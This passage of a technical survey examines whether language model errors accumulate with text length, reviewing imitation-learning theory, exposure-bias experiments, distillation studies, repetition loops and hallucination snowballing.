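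The learner's extra cost is provably at most $uT\epsilon$, provided that $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the learner's own states. The proof starts with a run in which the expert makes all $T$ choices. It then gives the learner the first choice, then the first two, and so on until the learner makes them all. Each step changes who makes one choice, which adds nothing to the cost if the learner agrees with the expert and at most $u$ if it doesn't. Since disagreements occur at rate $\epsilon$, the $T$ steps add at most $uT\epsilon$. If $u$ stays constant as the task gets longer, the extra cost grows at most in proportion to length.

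Much ordinary writing is probably recoverable in this sense. A writer who notices a false statement can correct it in the next sentence without deleting anything. In a string of brackets, however, no continuation after "([)" can make the nesting valid.

Recoverability alone does not prevent errors from accumulating under teacher forcing. It means that the expert could correct course after a mistake, but a model trained only on the expert's text may never have seen such a correction. The bound also holds only if the learner's error rate is low on its own prefixes, and teacher forcing does not measure that rate. Ross and colleagues designed the DAgger algorithm to train the learner on expert corrections in the situations its own mistakes lead to.

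### When the quadratic growth disappears

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard reason to distrust behavior cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is too pessimistic for the kind of training that language models actually receive. Their result has three conditions:

- The learner minimises log loss, the negative log-likelihood used in teacher forcing.
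- The same parameters serve every position, as they do in a transformer.
- The model class, meaning all the models that training could choose from, contains the expert.

For a deterministic expert, the model's expected shortfall in reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training texts, $|\Pi|$ is the number of models in the class, and $R$ is the largest total reward a text can receive. Text length does not appear directly.

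The proof uses the probability that the model departs from the expert anywhere in a text, whereas the older analysis averages errors over steps. The model and the expert write the same thing until the first departure, so the probability of a departure is the same whether the expert or the model supplies the prefixes. The mismatch between training and generation therefore does not affect this probability. A text with a departure can lose at most $R$.

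Such departures also become rare with enough data. If a candidate model would depart from the expert somewhere in 5% of texts, its chance of agreeing with all of 100 training texts is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, whether the texts have ten tokens or ten thousand. With a million candidates, about 370 training texts are enough to rule out every candidate this bad with 99% confidence. Ross and Bagnell's bound remains correct for a given $\epsilon$. The older analysis went wrong by bounding the error per step and then multiplying by the length to get the error per text.

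Counting wrong tokens would work as well as log loss if every candidate were deterministic and training found a perfect fit. Log loss keeps the guarantee when the fit is only approximate. It also extends to stochastic experts, such as people writing text, who may choose differently each time they are in the same state.

How the bound grows with length, for a fixed number of training texts, also depends on the reward:

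| Expert and parameters | One score for the whole text | Up to one point per token |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, shared parameters | No growth | Linear |
| Deterministic, separate parameters for each position | Linear | Quadratic |
| Stochastic, shared parameters | No growth | Linear |

Linear growth in the right-hand column means the average loss per token stays constant, so errors are not accumulating. Quadratic growth returns when each position has separate parameters, because the model has to learn each position from scratch and longer texts need a larger model class.

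Stochastic experts make learning slower. The shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$ instead of $1/N$, so halving it takes four times as many texts. If each token is worth one point, doubling the length of the texts also requires four times as many to keep the total shortfall fixed. Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can consult the expert during training. If no single action changes the expected future reward by much, twice as many texts are enough when the length doubles.

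Consulting the expert can still help on some tasks. In one construction, the expert's first action is very hard to imitate, but the right response to a poor first action is easy to learn. A learner that practises on its own mistakes needs only a few episodes, while one that sees only demonstrations needs a great many.

Foster and colleagues also ran a small language experiment. They trained a six-layer transformer to complete strings with three kinds of brackets, then used its output to train a second transformer of the same design from random starting weights. Because the designs matched, some setting of the second model's weights would reproduce the first model exactly. A completion scored 1 if it was valid and 0 if not. With the number of training strings fixed, the second model fell further behind the first as the completions got longer.

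The paper's introduction describes performance in this experiment as largely independent of length, which overstates the result. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to longer bracket strings being a harder task that needs a more complex model, and they show that a measure based on the size of the expert's weights also grew with length. That fits the theory, but it is indirect evidence because the experiment did not vary length while keeping difficulty constant. Their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game came closer to doing so, and there going from 50 to 500 steps did not significantly increase the shortfall. The clearest support for the theory therefore comes from control tasks, and the one language test is ambiguous.

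### When no available model fits

Language models are least likely to meet the condition that the model class contains the expert, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution. When no setting does, the model class is misspecified. This can happen when a model is too small for the variety of text on the internet, or when a small model learns from a much larger one. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study how far training then falls short of the best model in the class.

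They measure the difference between two distributions over whole texts by the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no texts in common:

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_w \Bigl(\sqrt{P(w)} - \sqrt{Q(w)}\Bigr)^2$$

With unlimited data, the trained model's distance from human text is at most $C$ times the distance of the best model in the class. Training does about as well as the class allows if this approximation factor $C$ stays constant as texts get longer, but the trained model can fall further behind the best one if $C$ grows.

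A hypothetical example shows why using log loss to choose between models can lead to a bad choice. Model A is perfect except in 0.1% of texts, where it gives every correct token a tenth of the probability it should have. Model B is slightly wrong at every token, which adds 0.002 per token to its loss.

| Text length | Extra loss per text, A | Extra loss per text, B | Distance, A | Distance, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
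| 10 tokens | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.3 | 2.0 | 0.002 | 0.8 |

Training with log loss selects Model B at both lengths. But B is worse than A when measured by the distance over whole texts, by a factor of five at 10 tokens and about 400 at 1,000. Log loss penalizes A's rare failures heavily because it adds up over the tokens of a text without limit, while the distance counts each failed text only once, however long it is.

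Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor for log loss can grow in proportion to length. They extend the result to other next-token objectives, including those behind some methods of online imitation learning, in which the learner acts during training. The extension covers any procedure that fits the predictions position by position, using the true distribution up to that point and the predictions already fitted. One such procedure, forward training, trains a predictor for the first step, lets it act, trains a second predictor on the resulting states, and so on. Training on the learner's own prefixes is therefore not enough to rule out this growth. They leave open whether online methods outside this definition can avoid it.

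The theorem doesn't show that errors must accumulate in general, because it relies on a specially built class of models with separate parameters for each position. The best model in that class is only $2^{-T}$ from the truth. At 20 tokens that distance is about one in a million, so even a twentyfold increase would be hard to notice. The result for ordinary log loss is more worrying, because the distance can start larger and grow in proportion to length until it reaches a constant level.

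The training data contains enough information to do better. The ρ-estimator, a method from statistics, keeps the approximation factor constant at any length. It compares candidate models in pairs by taking the ratio of the probabilities they assign to each whole text and passing it through a function that stays between −1 and 1, so a few terrible texts can't decide the outcome as they did for Model A. But the method is impractical for large models because it requires finding the candidate that does best against its strongest rival, and each ratio is a product over all the tokens of a text.

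Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can come close to this in general, even for simple models that apply a softmax to a weighted sum of fixed features. The proof assumes that learning parity with noise, a problem from cryptography, is hard. The problem is to find which hidden bits determine whether a sum is odd or even when some of the answers are wrong. Under this assumption, no such algorithm can keep the factor from growing almost as fast as some power of the length, though growth like the square root of the length remains possible.

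For these simple models with two possible tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues reduce the factor from about $T$ to about $T/K$ by learning the text in blocks of $K$ tokens, each treated as a unit, but the computation grows steeply with $K$. The hardness result doesn't apply when the learner has access to the true next-token probabilities, as when a small model is trained to imitate a large one.

### The assumption that decides

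Transformers share parameters across positions and train with log loss, so the first two of Foster and colleagues' conditions are not the problem. The theoretical answer depends on how closely the model class can match human text. An exact match is unrealistic, and Foster and colleagues do not strictly require one. Their guarantee survives if the best model is close to the expert in χ²-divergence:

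$$D_{\chi^2}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\left[\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}\right] - 1$$

This is far more demanding than requiring a small loss per token. Model B's misfit is only about 0.004 per token by this measure, but the ratios multiply, so over 1,000 tokens the divergence is about 53 and the guarantee is useless. To keep it useful for longer texts, the misfit at each token would have to shrink as the texts grow. No theorem here shows that large language models achieve this, so the 2024 result cannot rule out error accumulation in them.

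The negative results do not establish that errors accumulate either, since they concern worst-case model classes and tasks. In May 2026, Miranda proposed settling the question for working systems by measuring success at different lengths and checking whether LeCun's curve or the two-state model with recovery fits better. The proposal includes no results, and it concerns models paired with a verifier, which can recover in ways that a model generating alone cannot.

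## Experiments that swap the model's text for human text

The two main experiments compare how a model behaves after human-written prefixes with how it behaves after prefixes it generated itself. One found almost no difference, and the other found a large one. Both used small models that far larger ones have since superseded.

### Two ratios

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, started from the prediction that if model-written prefixes do harm, human prefixes should lead to better continuations. This advantage should grow with prefix length, because more errors can accumulate in a longer model-written prefix. The figures below come from the paper's final version, which appeared in 2021.

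The model received the first 20 tokens of a text as a prompt. A prefix of 20 to 100 more tokens followed, which was either human text or text that the model had sampled. The model then generated another 20 tokens, and only these counted towards the score. The ratio EB-M compares the two conditions:

$$\text{EB-M} = \frac{\text{score after human prefixes}}{\text{score after the model's own prefixes}}$$

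A ratio of 1 means the kind of prefix makes no difference, and 1.05 means the score is 5% higher after human text. Three of the scores (BLEU, Nist and METEOR) measure the quality of the continuations by their overlap with human text, and two others (backward BLEU and n-gram entropy) measure their diversity. Each run compared 10,000 continuations with a pool of 10,000 human passages, so EB-M shows whether the continuations resemble Wikipedia in general, and a fluent continuation unrelated to its prefix can still score well.

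The second ratio, EB-C, looks at how well the model predicts the single token that comes after the prefix $x$:

$$\text{EB-C} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{model}}\, D\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, p(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)}{\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{human}}\, D\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\, p(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)}$$

Here $D$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It can be the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to make the distributions equal, or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. Because EB-C compares errors, the error on the model's own prefixes goes in the numerator, so a value above 1 again means that these prefixes do harm.

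A toy model shows how the ratio works, though He and colleagues thought training would hardly ever produce such a model. In the true distribution, the strings AA, AB, BA and BB are equally likely. The model starts with A 90% of the time, and its next prediction is off by 0.4 after A and exact after B. Half of the true prefixes are A, so the average error after true prefixes is 0.2. The average error after the model's own prefixes is 0.36, so EB-C is 0.36 / 0.2 = 1.8.

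### A difference of one or two percent

The data came from WikiText-103, about 100 million words of Wikipedia text. For EB-M, He and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer-XL, a transformer that can carry context over from earlier stretches of text, on half of the data and kept the other half for comparison. EB-C requires the true next-token probabilities, which nobody knows for human text, so the researchers used a 16-layer Transformer-XL in place of the human writers, sampled a training set from it, and trained a 4-layer model on the samples.

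| Measure | 20-token prefix | 40 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-M, BLEU | 0.998 | 1.003 | 1.001 | 1.003 |
| EB-M, METEOR | 1.003 | 1.003 | 1.003 | 1.004 |
| EB-M, backward BLEU | 1.002 | 1.005 | 1.008 | 1.010 |
| EB-C, total variation | 1.005 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| EB-C, Jensen–Shannon | 1.019 | 1.013 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| *EB-M with shuffled human prefixes, BLEU* | 1.059 | 1.082 | 1.102 | 1.112 |
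| *EB-C with shuffled human prefixes, Jensen–Shannon* | 1.885 | 1.869 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

At most lengths, human prefixes improved the results by 1 or 2%, and often by less. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, which was about 0.01 for EB-C. The improvement grows fairly steadily with length only when measured by backward BLEU, which may reflect a slow loss of diversity, but it reaches only 1% at 100 tokens. A recurrent network gave similar results.

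Crowd workers also rated the continuations from 0 to 5. They judged the quality of each one before seeing its prefix, so that mistakes in the prefix would not affect the rating. With 60-token prefixes, quality averaged 3.61 after human text and 3.59 after the model's own text. Ratings for how well the continuation fitted the prefix averaged 3.93 and 3.80. Part of this second gap arises because it is harder to fit a flawed text than a good one. Neither gap clearly grew as the prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens.

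### Recovery after scrambled text

The last two rows of the table come from a harsher test, in which He and colleagues shuffled the words of the human prefix. Shuffling did far more damage than using the model's own text as the prefix. Replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones lowered the BLEU score by about 10%.

He et al. then let the model generate more text after the damaged prefix before measuring. The longer this continuation was, the less damage remained on both ratios. They call this ability to return to good text after a flawed prefix "self-recovery", and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias and keeps errors from building up.

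The examples in the paper show that recovery can be superficial. Given a shuffled article about a hurricane, the model produced grammatical sentences about a doctor, a crashed unit and a character named Razzi, whom it described as the first modern hurricane on record. Shuffled words are also an imperfect substitute for a model's own mistakes. If a model writes a false date in a well-formed sentence, it has no obvious sign that anything is wrong and may base later sentences on that date.

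### What a small ratio can hide

The shuffled prefixes provide a scale for judging the other results. Shuffling the words of the whole prefix raised EB-M by only 6 to 11%, so BLEU changes little even when the prefix is severely damaged, and an EB-M close to 1 is weak evidence that exposure bias is small. EB-C is more sensitive. Shuffling nearly doubled it, and the increase from the model's own prefixes was about 1 to 3% as large. The EB-C results are therefore better evidence that exposure bias was small in these models.

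EB-C also depends on how good the model is. The 4-layer model was poor, with a perplexity of 84 on Wikipedia text, compared with 24 for the model it learned from. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 84 corresponds to choosing among 84 equally likely tokens. Even after prefixes from the stand-in, the model put about 30% of its probability on the wrong tokens, and its own prefixes added at most 0.3 percentage points. If a model misplaced only 3%, the same increase would raise that share by 10%. But a better model would also generate better prefixes, so the increase would probably be smaller.

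Averages can also hide rare failures. An EB-C of 1.02 could mean that every text is slightly worse, or that one text in fifty has twice the usual error and the rest are fine. The second would matter much more to users and is closer to what people usually mean by exposure bias.

A model can have a low ratio and still write badly. He and colleagues point out that a model picking words by frequency alone, regardless of the prefix, would pass their test perfectly. Their earlier draft includes a more realistic case, ScratchGAN, a text generator trained without teacher forcing. It learns from a second network's attempts to tell its output from human text. Most of its EB-C values were below 1, meaning that it predicted better after its own text than after the reference text, but it still performed worse overall than an ordinary language model.

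### Excess accumulated error

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. They used a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-103 to approximate the true distribution. They gave the original GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of each of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue to a maximum of 512 tokens.

At each position $t$, they measured the KL divergence between the stand-in's next-token probabilities and GPT-2's. Call it $\epsilon_t$ when the prefix comes from the true distribution and $r_t$ when GPT-2 has generated it. The totals up to length $l$ are $E(l) = \sum_{t \le l} \epsilon_t$ and $R(l) = \sum_{t \le l} r_t$, and the second is known as the regret. The excess accumulated error is

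$$\text{ExAccErr}(l) = \frac{R(l) - E(l)}{E(l)} \times 100\%$$

If GPT-2 predicted equally well after both kinds of prefix, the result would be 0%. A value of 50% means its total error is 50% larger after its own text than after human text.

Arora and colleagues report that total error grew "near-quadratically" with length and that the excess grew almost linearly. The measured values are far below the quadratic upper bound from imitation learning, although the wording suggests they are close to it. At 512 tokens, that bound would allow an excess of about 51,000%, while the highest value in their comparison of decoding methods is 70%. If the excess rises linearly to 61% at 512 tokens, as with greedy decoding, doubling the length from 256 tokens multiplies the total error by about 2.5, compared with 2 for a constant error rate and 4 for purely quadratic growth.

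The decoding method made a large difference. Top-k sampling draws only from the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to $p$.

| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token sequences | Distinct tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 | 7,833 |
| Beam search, 5 partial texts | 70% | 0.81 | 10,966 |
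| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 | 23,729 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 | 25,225 |
| Top-k sampling, $k = 100$ | 35% | 0.17 | 26,251 |
| Top-p sampling, $p = 0.94$ | 49% | 0.22 | 22,582 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 | 28,739 |

The paper is inconsistent about greedy decoding, which it also puts at over 70% in the caption to its growth curve.

### Does the excess cause bad text?

Arora and colleagues conclude that accumulated errors lead to repetitive, incoherent text. They reason that changing the decoding method doesn't change GPT-2 or its error on human prefixes, so the differences in quality must come from what happens during generation. This is right, but it doesn't show that exposure bias is the cause. Greedy decoding and beam search would produce unusual text even from a perfectly fitted model, so the decoding method could cause both the repetition and the large excess error,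 without one causing the other. Repetition loops also have their own dynamic, which the next section covers.

The excess did not always rise with repetition or randomness. Beam search had a larger excess than greedy decoding but less repetition and a wider vocabulary. Raising the temperature to 1.2 makes text more random than the model's learned distribution, which should make the prefixes stranger, yet it produced the smallest excess. This may be because neither version of GPT-2 can predict much after very random text, so their predictions become more alike. The 39% for plain sampling is the fairest figure for exposure bias, since no other method in the table follows the learned distribution.

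Even this figure is questionable, because the stand-in for human text was itself a language model adapted to Wikipedia, and its predictions may not be sensible after an odd prefix. If they become erratic, GPT-2's disagreement with them counts as GPT-2's error. The measurement can also miss real errors, because both models started as the same GPT-2 and may share its weaknesses. If GPT-2 starts repeating a sentence and both models give another repetition a similarly high probability, the measured error will be close to zero even though the text is very poor.

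The original GPT-2 had also not been fine-tuned on WikiText-103, so the experiment doesn't compare the model's own text with the kind it trained on. If GPT-2 drifts from an encyclopedic style into that of an ordinary web page, the stand-in will still favour Wikipedia-like text, and their predictions may diverge more and more even if GPT-2 is writing a good web page. Some of the 39% could therefore come from the difference between two kinds of human writing.

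Arora and colleagues also compared both kinds of error with the logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity. The correlation was 0.9997 for the average error on human prefixes and only 0.40 for the regret per token. The first figure is expected because log perplexity and that error differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the model. The second supports their claim that perplexity on human text misses errors that arise during generation. But the calculation compares different text lengths for a single model, so it doesn't show whether models with better perplexity have less exposure bias.

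### Why the results disagree

The definitions are not the main reason, because the two measures are closely related. If EB-C used KL divergence, its value at position $t$ would be $r_t / \epsilon_t$, and

$$\frac{R(l)}{E(l)} = \frac{\sum_{t \le l} \epsilon_t \,(r_t/\epsilon_t)}{\sum_{t \le l} \epsilon_t}$$

The excess accumulated error is then a weighted average of EB-C minus 1 across positions. He et al. found an excess of about 1 or 2% on that scale, compared with 39% for GPT-2 under plain sampling.

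Part of the gap comes from length. If GPT-2's excess under plain sampling also rose linearly, it would have been only about 8 or 9% after 100 generated tokens, the longest prefix that He and colleagues tested.

The choice of divergence probably matters too. Suppose the true distribution gives one token a probability of 0.9 and its only alternative 0.1. If the model's probability for the first token falls from 0.1 to 0.001, total variation distance rises from 0.80 to 0.90, but KL divergence rises from 1.8 to 5.9. A few severe mistakes can therefore dominate Arora and colleagues' measure while hardly affecting EB-C.

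Another difference is that He and colleagues' small model had been trained on samples from the model used to judge it, whereas GPT-2 was judged against a version of itself that had since specialised in Wikipedia. This is a strong reason to trust EB-C more as a measure of exposure bias. But the EB-C test stopped at 100 tokens and used a weak model, so it can't rule out a larger effect in longer texts. Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

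### Measurements on distilled models

In 2026, several groups used the same approach to study knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger "teacher". The teacher's probabilities are the target by definition, and researchers can compute them after any prefix, so they don't need a stand-in for human writers. However, the results show only how well the student imitates the teacher, and the teacher may become unreliable on text the student has written.

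In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the excess in models that answer questions about images, using 1,000 held-out examples with answers longer than 100 tokens. With supervised fine-tuning or standard distillation, the excess rose quickly and then levelled off at around 30%.

This is a sizeable effect, but it differs from the steady growth that Arora and colleagues reported. The student's error on its own prefixes stops growing relative to the baseline once it is 30% higher.

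Chen and colleagues' own method kept the excess between −10% and 10%. During training, the student samples a next token after a correct prefix and learns to match the teacher's prediction for the token after that. Training on this single step beyond the correct text was apparently enough to remove most of the gap. Negative values mean that the student was closer to the teacher on its own text than on the teacher's. Chen and colleagues present these values as a success in the main text, but as a sign of remaining exposure bias in an appendix. The appendix's interpretation fits the definition better, because an excess of zero means that the source of the prefix makes no difference.

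A falling excess can also be misleading, because it is a ratio. Suppose a student's error is 1.0 on the teacher's text and 1.3 on its own, an excess of 30%. If training raises the error on the teacher's text to 1.3 and leaves the other unchanged, the excess drops to zero although the student has not improved on its own text.

Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, avoid this problem by reporting both parts of the error:

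$$\text{error on the student's text} = \text{error on the teacher's text} + \text{exposure bias}$$

One experiment compared two training targets for a 3-billion-parameter student of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model: the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities, and a mixture of those probabilities with single tokens sampled from the teacher. The mixture made the student worse at imitating the teacher on the teacher's text, but it reduced exposure bias enough that total error fell, and benchmark scores improved.

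Wang and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing steps where the next token must be exact, such as a plus sign in a calculation, from steps where several words would do, such as "excellent" or "great". They define a step's sensitivity as how much the student's error along the way would rise if one particular token were forced at that step and the teacher wrote everything else. This resembles the number $u$ that Ross and colleagues use for recoverability, but it measures the student's failures to imitate the teacher rather than the harm to the text. If Wang and colleagues are right, exposure bias should be larger in mathematics and code than in open-ended prose. That may be another reason why He and colleagues, who tested only Wikipedia-style prose in detail, found so little of it. They also warned that it could be worse in other tasks.

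Methods that never train on the student's text can also reduce the excess error. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (*DISTILLLENS*, 2026) use a fixed set of texts to train a student to match the teacher's intermediate layers as well as its final predictions. They report less excess error than with standard distillation, but they show only curves and don't state the values. The result fits Schmidt's view that anything that improves a model's behaviour on unfamiliar prefixes should help.

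Benchmark scores cannot replace such measurements. *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gives more weight to teacher tokens to which the student already assigns relatively high probability, to bring training closer to what the student will generate. The method raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter student from 58.0% to 62.6% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, an easier set, accuracy fell slightly, from 83.5% to 83.0%. The gain on MATH500 could have come from reduced exposure bias, or simply from the reweighting making the teacher's solutions easier to learn from.

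### What a decisive test would need

A better experiment would use a source of text whose true next-token probabilities are known even after a mistake, such as a computer program that writes text, makes occasional errors and corrects them according to fixed rules. Researchers could train a model on the program's output and compare the model's predictions with the true probabilities after any prefix, including unusual ones. The drawback is that such text would be much simpler than human writing.

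Experiments with real text need more closely matched prefixes, because a model's own prefix can differ from a human one in topic and style as well as in mistakes. Editors could correct only the mistakes in a generated passage, and the model could then continue both the original and the corrected version. Any difference between the continuations would come from the mistakes.

A continuation also has to be judged by a standard that suits its prefix. He and colleagues give the example of a chatbot asked what it did yesterday, with the reference answer "I watched a movie". If the model is given "I watched", it has a good chance of completing the reference. If it instead begins with "I went" and continues "to school", the answer is just as good, but a comparison with the reference would count it as an error. In translation and dialogue, simply swapping prefixes can therefore make exposure bias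 look much worse than it is.

Plain sampling should be the main condition, with greedy decoding and beam search tested separately. The results should include the error at each position over thousands of tokens, both in absolute terms and as ratios. They should also show how the error varies between texts, because a few texts with very large errors may not be visible in the average. Repeating the test on models of different sizes would show whether exposure bias shrinks as models fit human text better.

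Such a test should also record the model's confidence, because the divergences that Arora et al. and He et al. used count both overconfidence and underconfidence as error.

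## How a model's own mistakes and repetitions lead to more

A language model conditions on everything it has already generated, so one mistake or repeated sentence can make another more likely. This may be because the model predicts poorly after text unlike its training data, or because it has correctly learned that text with errors tends to contain more of them. These explanations differ on whether larger models should be less prone to this feedback and whether it counts as exposure bias.

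### Repetition loops

The best-known case is the loop, in which a model generates the same sentence over and over. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that decoding methods that look for the most probable text, such as beam search, can get stuck in loops. In some of their examples, each repetition made the next one more probable. They proposed top-p sampling to avoid such loops.

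Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured this feedback by manually repeating sentences. In "I love oranges. I love oranges.", for example, they compared the probability of the second "oranges" with that of the first, using a 750-million-parameter transformer trained on WikiText-103. They repeated 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random words, each 100 times.

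After a single copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than the first time, even in the random sentences. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. They rose fastest for sentences that were probable to begin with, the kind that greedy decoding generates.

Sampling often stops a model from repeating a sentence because a single different token breaks the match with the previous copy. If each token of a 12-token sentence has a 90% probability of matching, the chance of a full repeat is $0.9^{12}$, or 28%. At 99% per token, it is 89%. Greedy decoding repeats the sentence every time in both cases because it always picks the most likely token. In Xu and colleagues' tests, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in greedy continuations were repeats, compared with 1.4% under top-p sampling and 1.1% in human text. Xu and colleagues think He and colleagues' model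 recovered from bad prefixes because its output was sampled.

Sampling does not always prevent loops. *Improving Diversity of Neural Text Generation via Inverse Probability Weighting* (2021) reports loops among 5,000 texts that GPT-2 Small generated with top-p sampling. The loops started when a few draws happened to pick repeated words. In the paper's example, nearly all the probability was on the repeated words by the third round, so other words were unlikely to be drawn.

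Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, asked whether exposure bias causes the loops. They found mistakes in GPT-2's text before the loops began, and the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes internally at each position) drifted away from their usual range. They concluded that exposure bias was probably part of the cause. But the drift is weak evidence, because repetitive text would produce unusual hidden states however the repetition began.

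A remedy tested by Xu and colleagues offers some support for the idea that loops come from a gap in the training data. Only 0.02% of sentences in WikiText-103 repeat the one before, so models get little training on what should follow a repeat. The researchers fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that trained it to give each successive copy a lower probability. The probabilities then fell with repetition instead of rising, and the share of repeated sentences under greedy decoding dropped from 14.5% to 2.9%. Unlikelihood training, which penalises words the model has already used, did not stop the rise. The support is limited because a penalty aimed directly at repetition could suppress loops whatever their cause.

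The 0.02% figure also makes repetition look less reasonable than it is, because it is an average over all sentences, while a model in a loop has to predict what follows five identical ones. Human text with five identical sentences in a row is probably a refrain, spam or a computer log, and a sixth copy is quite likely. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) found that loops correlate with repetition in the training data, which suggests that models learn at least some of this repetition from human text. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on small models that transcribe documents, likewise argues that decoding alone does not explain loops.

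### False reasons for a wrong answer

A model can also generate false claims in support of a mistake it has just made. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4 on three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions:

- Is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? The correct answer was always yes.
- Has any US senator both represented a given state and attended a given college? The correct answer was always no.
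- Does a series of flights connect two cities, given a list of 12 flights? The correct answer was always no.

A wrong answer therefore required a false claim that was easy to check, such as a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight that wasn't on the list. For example, GPT-4 answered no when asked whether 9,791 is prime, and gave the factors 13 and 751. In a new session, it answered that 9,791 is divisible by neither.

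| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
| Senators | 30.6% | 64.1% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |

On average, ChatGPT rejected about two-thirds of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. For the claims about senators, the paper gives ChatGPT's rejection rate as 68.6%, but its counts, 98 out of 153, come to 64.1%.

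Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the models answering before they explained. More than 95% of answers began with "Yes" or "No", but questions about prime numbers and flight routes take more steps to work out than a transformer can generally carry out before producing a single token. The model therefore had to guess, and because the guess stayed in the prefix, a coherent explanation had to support it.

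Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the average error rate from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. When GPT-4 still answered wrongly, its reasoning usually contained a false claim, which it rejected in 55 of 58 cases when asked about it separately. Raising the sampling temperature as high as 0.9 made little difference.

Zhang and colleagues consider exposure bias the likely cause, but it can't explain the initial wrong answer, because that answer comes directly after a human-written question, much like the wrong first choice in the path-star task. Exposure bias could at most explain the false claims that follow. Even there, a human who has written "No, it is not prime" will normally go on to give factors, so a model that does the same is following the usual pattern.

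The experiment also doesn't show how many of the false claims the wrong answer caused. Checking whether 13 divides a number is easier than finding the number's factors, so a model might name false factors even if it hadn't answered the question first. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this by asking for the factors directly, or by starting the model's answer with the correct "Yes". They also don't report how often the models rejected true claims, so a general tendency to answer "no" may have inflated the rejection rates.

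The percentages describe two models from 2023. Many later models reason at length before they answer, so they don't have to guess in the first word. An early mistake in the reasoning or in a previous turn can still cause later errors, even in newer models. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested models on data analysis that continued over many turns. Failures to recall, update or build on earlier work accounted for 52% of GPT-5.4's incorrect turns and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. The most common failure of this kind was a turn that was correct in itself but relied on a wrong result from an earlier turn.

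### The running-sum experiment

A model can rely on an earlier wrong result without getting worse at the task, just as an accountant who carries forward a wrong balance may do every later addition correctly. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes this failure in agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions. Later steps reuse a faulty table or assumption as if it were right, and the outcome can be consistent but wrong. A test of whether mistakes also make new mistakes more likely has to score each step separately from the result it inherited.

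Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed such a test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number, add it to the running total and report the new total. A turn counted as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without written reasoning.

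Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so LeCun's formula, which assumes a constant error rate, would not fit these results.

The longer context alone could explain this decline. Sinha and colleagues therefore replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, any loss of accuracy since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. Length could not explain any further drop at the same turn when the history contained errors.

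Even after an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Larger models largely overcame the effect of length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as errors became more common.

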